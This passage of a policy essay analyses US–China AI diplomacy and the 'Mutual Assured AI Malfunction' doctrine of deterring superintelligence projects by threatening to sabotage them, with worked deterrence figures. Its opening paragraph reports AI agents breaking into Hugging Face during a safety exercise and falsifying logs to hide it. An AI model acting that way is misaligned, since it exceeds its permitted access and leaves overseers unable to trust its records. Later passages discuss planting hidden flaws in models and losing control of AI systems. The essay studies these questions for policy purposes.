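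The channel resembles the hotline of 1963 more than a treaty on training. It could help if an AI system acted on its own. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. If something similar happened to a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. That would also build some of the staff and habits a treaty would need. The falsified logs also show a problem for verification, because inspectors could not rely on records that an AI system was able to alter.

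Neither the United States nor China has agreed to limit AI training. Trump told CBS News in November that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the United States "in a deep second position" (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026). On 19 November, before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi has sounded more willing to regulate. He said in the summer that AI should stay "always under human control", and called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems. But a government can adopt all of these without slowing its companies down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety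 talks*).

Four days after Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments at a summit in Barbados to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about accidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Without American consent, such a framework could still help other countries learn from accidents, but could not limit training in American data centres.

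## Deterring AI projects by the threat of sabotage

Governments that will not agree to limit AI training could still deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that goes too far. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if one state tried to gain sole control of a superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished.

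### From spying to missile strikes

Rivals have reason to stop a state's superintelligence project whether or not that state could control the result, since a controlled superintelligence could let the state dominate its rivals and an uncontrolled one would endanger everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues see little hope in a voluntary halt, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because satellites could easily spot the site and China would not wait for the result without acting.

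They describe a ladder of responses, each more violent and easier to notice than the one before.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupting a data centre or its power station, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or their power stations |
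| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might not realise that hackers had spoiled one. Hidden sabotage protects the saboteur and can delay a project, but it doesn't deter developers who blame bad luck, because they don't learn that carrying on is dangerous.

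"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is already the default and that states only have to recognise it. The paper still recommends that governments make MAIM more stable by telling each other which acts would provoke which response, building data centres far from cities, and not fortifying them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. It also recommends letting rivals observe AI projects, in the spirit of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory.

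The precedents cited for this claim give it mixed support. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place and both countries built the bomb. Israel did bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran, but neither Iraq nor Iran could respond with nuclear weapons. A Chinese attack on an American AI project, or an American attack on a Chinese one, would be the first such attack on a nuclear-armed country.

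### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is complete. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept that MAIM only partly resembles mutual assured destruction. They compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, and say MAIM does not depend on retaliation, or even on the victim knowing who attacked.

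The shift to an earlier moment follows from what superintelligence might do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for a nuclear standoff, in which striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

(cost of trying + (1 − *π*) × damage from retaliation) / *π*,

where *π* is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to reply. If trying costs 10 and retaliation would cost 1,000, the prize has to exceed about 122 when *π* is 90 per cent, but 9,100 when it is 10 per cent. A survivable arsenal therefore makes attacking pointless. In a race to superintelligence, by this argument, the loser has no second strike, so it has to act before the race ends.

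A threat merely to stop a project also has a weakness that Iklé would have recognised. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, pointed out that a state loses "essentially the same" by giving up a project as by having it sabotaged. Suppose, in the compliance inequality, that restraint is worth 100 to a state, success 1,000, and a failed attempt 90, because the state loses only the 10 it spent. It will then try unless its chance of success is below about 1.1 per cent. If the rival's response also does other damage and leaves the state with 40, the limit rises to 6.25 per cent, but the response is then punishment and carries all the risks of a wider war.

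Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that continues its AI project. The state would have to spend money on protecting the project, which leaves less for research. If rivals threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous methods, the state also has a reason to choose safer ones. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it is a much weaker claim than the one made for nuclear deterrence.

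### Five claims behind the threat

For the threat to hold back a superintelligence project, five things have to be true:

1. A rival can see the project nearing the danger point.
2. It can disable the project.
3. The damage buys enough time to matter.
4. The threat is believable and does not start a war.
5. The threatened state gives way instead of hiding or protecting its project.

If the five were independent, each would need to be about 87 per cent likely for the whole argument to have an even chance of being right. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, divides the argument differently. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to strip it of its power, 60 per cent on China then delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and 60 per cent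 on the United States backing down. The product is about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show that an argument can be doubtful even when each of its steps is plausible.

### Seeing the danger in time

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that rivals should act when a state starts an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research and development needed to build their successors. David Abecassis's MIRI essay *Refining MAIM* objects that this is about the last moment when anyone could react. A developer can also approach that point in small steps, none of which would justify an attack, and a foreign government would know even less than the developer about what its next model will be able to do.

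AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, adds that spies might watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that had needed much less money and computing than American ones. Washington might also sabotage a harmless project if it saw China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and thought they were for building superintelligence. Developers also have reason to spread false information about their progress, and spies checking on a rival may bring home the secrets needed to catch up.

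Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threshold can still deter. American generals have said they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining what would count, and nobody has tested them by shutting down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious when it happens, so a vague threshold does no harm there. When the act is running a fleet of AI systems that do research inside a data centre, both the threshold and the act are unclear.

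How much this matters depends on how fast automated research is. If the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are right, the line Hendrycks and colleagues drew may not be far off. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that even a tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress in one. Suppose that a decisive lead takes ten years of research at the ordinary pace, and that a rival needs two months to notice and two more to decide and attack.

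- At ten times the ordinary pace, the project takes a year, and the rival has eight months to spare.
- At thirty times, it takes four months, and the rival has no time to spare.
- At a hundred times, it takes just over five weeks and finishes before the rival has noticed.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the process taking months to years, and that if it proved too fast, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line with a wider margin. If so, the threat of sabotage is enough by itself only when progress is fairly slow. If progress were very slow, the threat would be unnecessary, because no state would gain a decisive lead. Delaney places the threat's useful range between these extremes, when the transition lasts months or years.

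### Disabling a project

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the RAND commentary's objection that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues want to disable only one project, which for now depends on a few enormous, hot and conspicuous data centres that nobody can defend against hypersonic missiles. Both positions may be right, since destroying a project is much easier than destroying a country's AI industry, but an industry that survives can start another project.

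The closest thing to a test came on 1 March 2026, during the Iran war, when Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and another came down near a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, and that it knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region. The strikes cut power and damaged buildings, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Banks, payment systems and ride-hailing services in the Gulf were disrupted for more than a day, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

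A few cheap drones disabled large Amazon sites for at least six months. In September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. But *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) also reports that most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

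A frontier training run would be harder to move than a bank's website, because it needs thousands of closely connected chips, and spare ones are scarce. But its weights are easy to copy, so a developer who keeps a recent copy at another site would lose little training progress if sabotage destroyed the machines.

The attacks are weaker evidence of whether the threat of sabotage restrains anyone. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, and were not trying to stop a superintelligence. Data centres were targets on both sides of the war. A strike on 11 March hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah and disrupted the pay of Iranian soldiers. The same day, an Iranian outlet listed 29 technology sites as future targets (CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*). In April an Iranian general threatened OpenAI's planned $30 billion Stargate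 campus in Abu Dhabi if the United States bombed Iranian power stations, so he was trying to protect the power stations rather than restrain an AI project. Iran's security chief has since renewed the threat to attack American-owned data centres if the war resumes (CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*).

According to a legal analysis by Just Security, Iran was already in an armed conflict with both the Emirates and Bahrain when it hit the data centres. The strikes show that missiles and drones can disable AI infrastructure, but not that a state would risk using them in peacetime against a nuclear power.

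### How much time sabotage buys

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI's essay. A developer whose training run goes wrong can return to the last good saved version, and one whose chips start failing can switch off the rest before the attack spreads. In war games that Abecassis describes, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had not seen it halt either, though he admits the sample is small.

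A late attack also delays a project less than an early one. Suppose a project's speed is proportional to its number of chips. If an attack destroys a share *x* of them, the remaining work takes 1/(1 − *x*) times as long. The table shows the resulting delay.

| Chips destroyed | Delay if 12 months of work remain | Delay if 3 months remain | Delay if 1 month remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 6 weeks | 11 days | 4 days |
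| 50% | 12 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 90% | 9 years | 27 months | 9 months |

The longest estimates of the delay are too high, because the victim would replace lost chips by buying new ones or taking them from ordinary services. The trade-off between striking early and being sure matters more than the exact estimates. A rival that strikes early gains the most time but has the weakest evidence, while one that waits until it is sure may gain only a few days. Faster automated research makes this worse, because the project needs less time to finish once the rival is sure.

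Defenders of MAIM have some good replies. Chips come from a fragile supply chain, which Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could block for months or years. Stealing a model's weights would also help a rival catch up, even if it didn't delay the leading project. Delaney suggests that a saboteur could plant hidden flaws in a model, or just claim to have done so, and make its owner afraid to trust it with military work. That could undermine a decisive lead with little effort, although an owner convinced that it was about to win might take the risk.

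Delaying a rival's AI project by sabotage helps only if someone uses the delay to reduce the danger. If the saboteur uses it to finish its own superintelligence, the danger remains, with the two states' positions reversed.

### Threatening without starting a war

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the target of sabotage can deter the saboteur too. A 2018 American policy review said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might then prefer the uncertain prospect of American domination to risking nuclear war by sabotaging an American project.

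Suppose America's rivals rate the harm from American domination at 100 and from war at 500, and that an attack has an even chance of stopping the project and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war. The expected harm from war is then 25, so attacking makes sense only if they see more than a 50 per cent chance that the project would otherwise lead to domination. If an American promise to retaliate raises the chance of war to 10 per cent, attacking never makes sense, even if they are certain of being dominated. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States make credible commitments to respond to attacks on American AI systems, for example with sanctions. Adopting this advice would undermine MAIM while America's rivals relied on it.

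Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would start with small acts and raise the pressure gradually, which would show that they were serious before anyone fired a missile. They also expect norms to change. People now see training a large model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous, but Hendrycks and Khoja think a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and stopping it as self-defence. Delaney agrees that attitudes can shift quickly, and notes that cyberattacks are already routine. The threat of limited cyber sabotage is therefore quite believable, unlike the threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres, but it is also the least likely kind of attack to stop a determined project.

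The threat of sabotage would be most believable during a war that had already started for another reason, the situation both sides most want to avoid. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI sites would look less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would itself make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

The threat could also make a crisis harder to control. Rehman and colleagues expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja object that the fear comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They are right that publishing a theory did not create the danger, but a declared policy of sabotage would prepare armed forces and publics for attacks launched on uncertain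 evidence and give each side a reason to strike the other's cyber units first.

### Giving way, hiding or digging in

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its project. Underground data centres would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones and could cost several hundred billion dollars, leaving less money for chips. A rival could sabotage the site during construction, and building underground would not protect it from a disloyal employee. If a state built underground anyway, Hendrycks and Khoja would take that as confirmation that it meant to dominate.

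That inference is unsafe, because a state that only fears attack would also protect its data centres. Mazarr recommends that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its AI systems so that nobody is tempted to strike them, and that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI sector, together with defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. They would neither try to win the race nor restrict its pace. They model their strategy on the survivable nuclear forces of the Cold War, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare protected data centres to missile defences. The choice between these comparisons depends on whether a protected data centre could produce a decisive lead as well as survive an attack, and it could.

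MAIM has a similar conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to guard their model weights closely so that terrorists cannot steal them. But rivals can see and sabotage a project only if its security is imperfect, and Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM to work should avoid the highest standard of cybersecurity. A company cannot easily make its systems vulnerable to the Chinese government while keeping everyone else out.

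The case for resilience depends on AI progress being gradual. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and to take years to turn into military strength. There would then be no single moment when anyone would be tempted to strike. He accepts that leaders might believe otherwise, and the argument weakens if automated research turns a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability. Resilience would also not reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system, and a data centre that can survive attacks is harder to shut down in an emergency.

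The leading state could instead try to make its rival less afraid. Other governments fear that the United States would use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling". Delaney suggests that Washington could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to create a successor without that rule. He doubts that Washington would limit itself this much. China would also have to verify that these restrictions were in the model, which would again require inspection.

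### Sabotage, a treaty or both

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be "toothless", but they want inspections once a standoff exists. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for countries to agree on a moratorium and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. MIRI's draft treaty also keeps sabotage and military attack as a last resort. The camps disagree mainly about where to draw the line. MIRI's essay would draw it much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, where outsiders can see a breach and have time to respond.

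| | Sabotage alone | Treaty alone | Treaty backed by the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How rivals find out** | Spies, hackers and satellites | Inspectors, records and intelligence | All of these |
| **How they respond** | Whatever each government judges necessary | Protests, sanctions, withdrawal | Agreed steps, with sabotage near the end |
| **What a complying state gets** | Nothing definite, since nobody has agreed what complying means | The other side's restraint | The other side's restraint and a promise not to attack |
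| **Main danger** | An attack based on a mistake | A violator finishes before sanctions hurt | Rivals use inspections to choose targets |

A simple calculation shows the advantage of combining a treaty with the threat of sabotage. Suppose that spies alone would detect half of all secret projects in time, while inspectors would detect 90 per cent. Suppose also that sabotage would stop 80 per cent of detected projects, and sanctions 30 per cent. Sabotage without a treaty would then stop 40 per cent of attempts, a treaty enforced only by sanctions 27 per cent, and a treaty enforced by sabotage 72 per cent. In the earlier examples, a state that valued successful cheating at 200 complied if others could stop at least 62.5 per cent of attempts, so only the combination would deter it. If the state valued success at 1,000, others had to stop nearly 94 per cent, which none of the three arrangements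 would achieve. Governments would then also need to make complying more valuable, or convince each other that winning would be a disaster.

These figures don't account for the possibility that, under the combined arrangement, states may stop admitting inspectors because their rivals are planning attacks. Inspections would then detect fewer than 90 per cent of projects.

### Whether threatened states admit inspectors

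Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway" to cooperation. They argue that governments will not hurry to build a verification system without a strong reason, and that the fear of sabotage gives them one. A state that shows its data centres are only serving customers protects them from a mistaken attack. Delaney also thinks that whether a standoff lasted would depend on verification, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first.

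MIRI's essay argues that using the threat of sabotage to gain access to AI projects is circular, because a state must already be able to see a forbidden project to threaten sabotage in response to it. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI. That would be blackmail, and any access gained this way would deserve careful checking.

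Coe and Vaynman's trade-off suggests that a complying state would admit inspectors only if they lowered the chance of a mistaken attack enough to outweigh the extra damage an attack could do. Suppose a closed state faces a 20 per cent chance of a mistaken attack that would do 40 units of damage, an expected loss of 8. Inspectors would make a mistake less likely, but what they learned would make any attack more precise, raising the damage to 100. The state should let them in if they cut the chance to 5 per cent, which lowers its expected loss to 5, but not if they cut it only to 10 per cent, which raises the loss to 10. A threat of attack can therefore encourage inspection only where openness reliably makes a state safer, and the bombing of Iranian plants that inspectors had visited almost daily has made that harder to believe.

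AI inspections may help a missile planner less than nuclear inspections do, because satellites already show where the large data centres are. But they may make cyber sabotage, a rival's most likely form of attack, easier, because a measuring device on a data centre's network could give hackers a way in. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether the operator was complying. This would reveal little, but both governments would have to trust the software, and neither could let the other write it alone.

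Governments could also limit their threats to sites that refuse inspection, starting with a halt to chip deliveries. States would then gain by allowing inspections, and a mistake would be easy to correct. A state would have good reason to hide whatever it could if other governments kept the right to sabotage any project that worried them, even one they had inspected.
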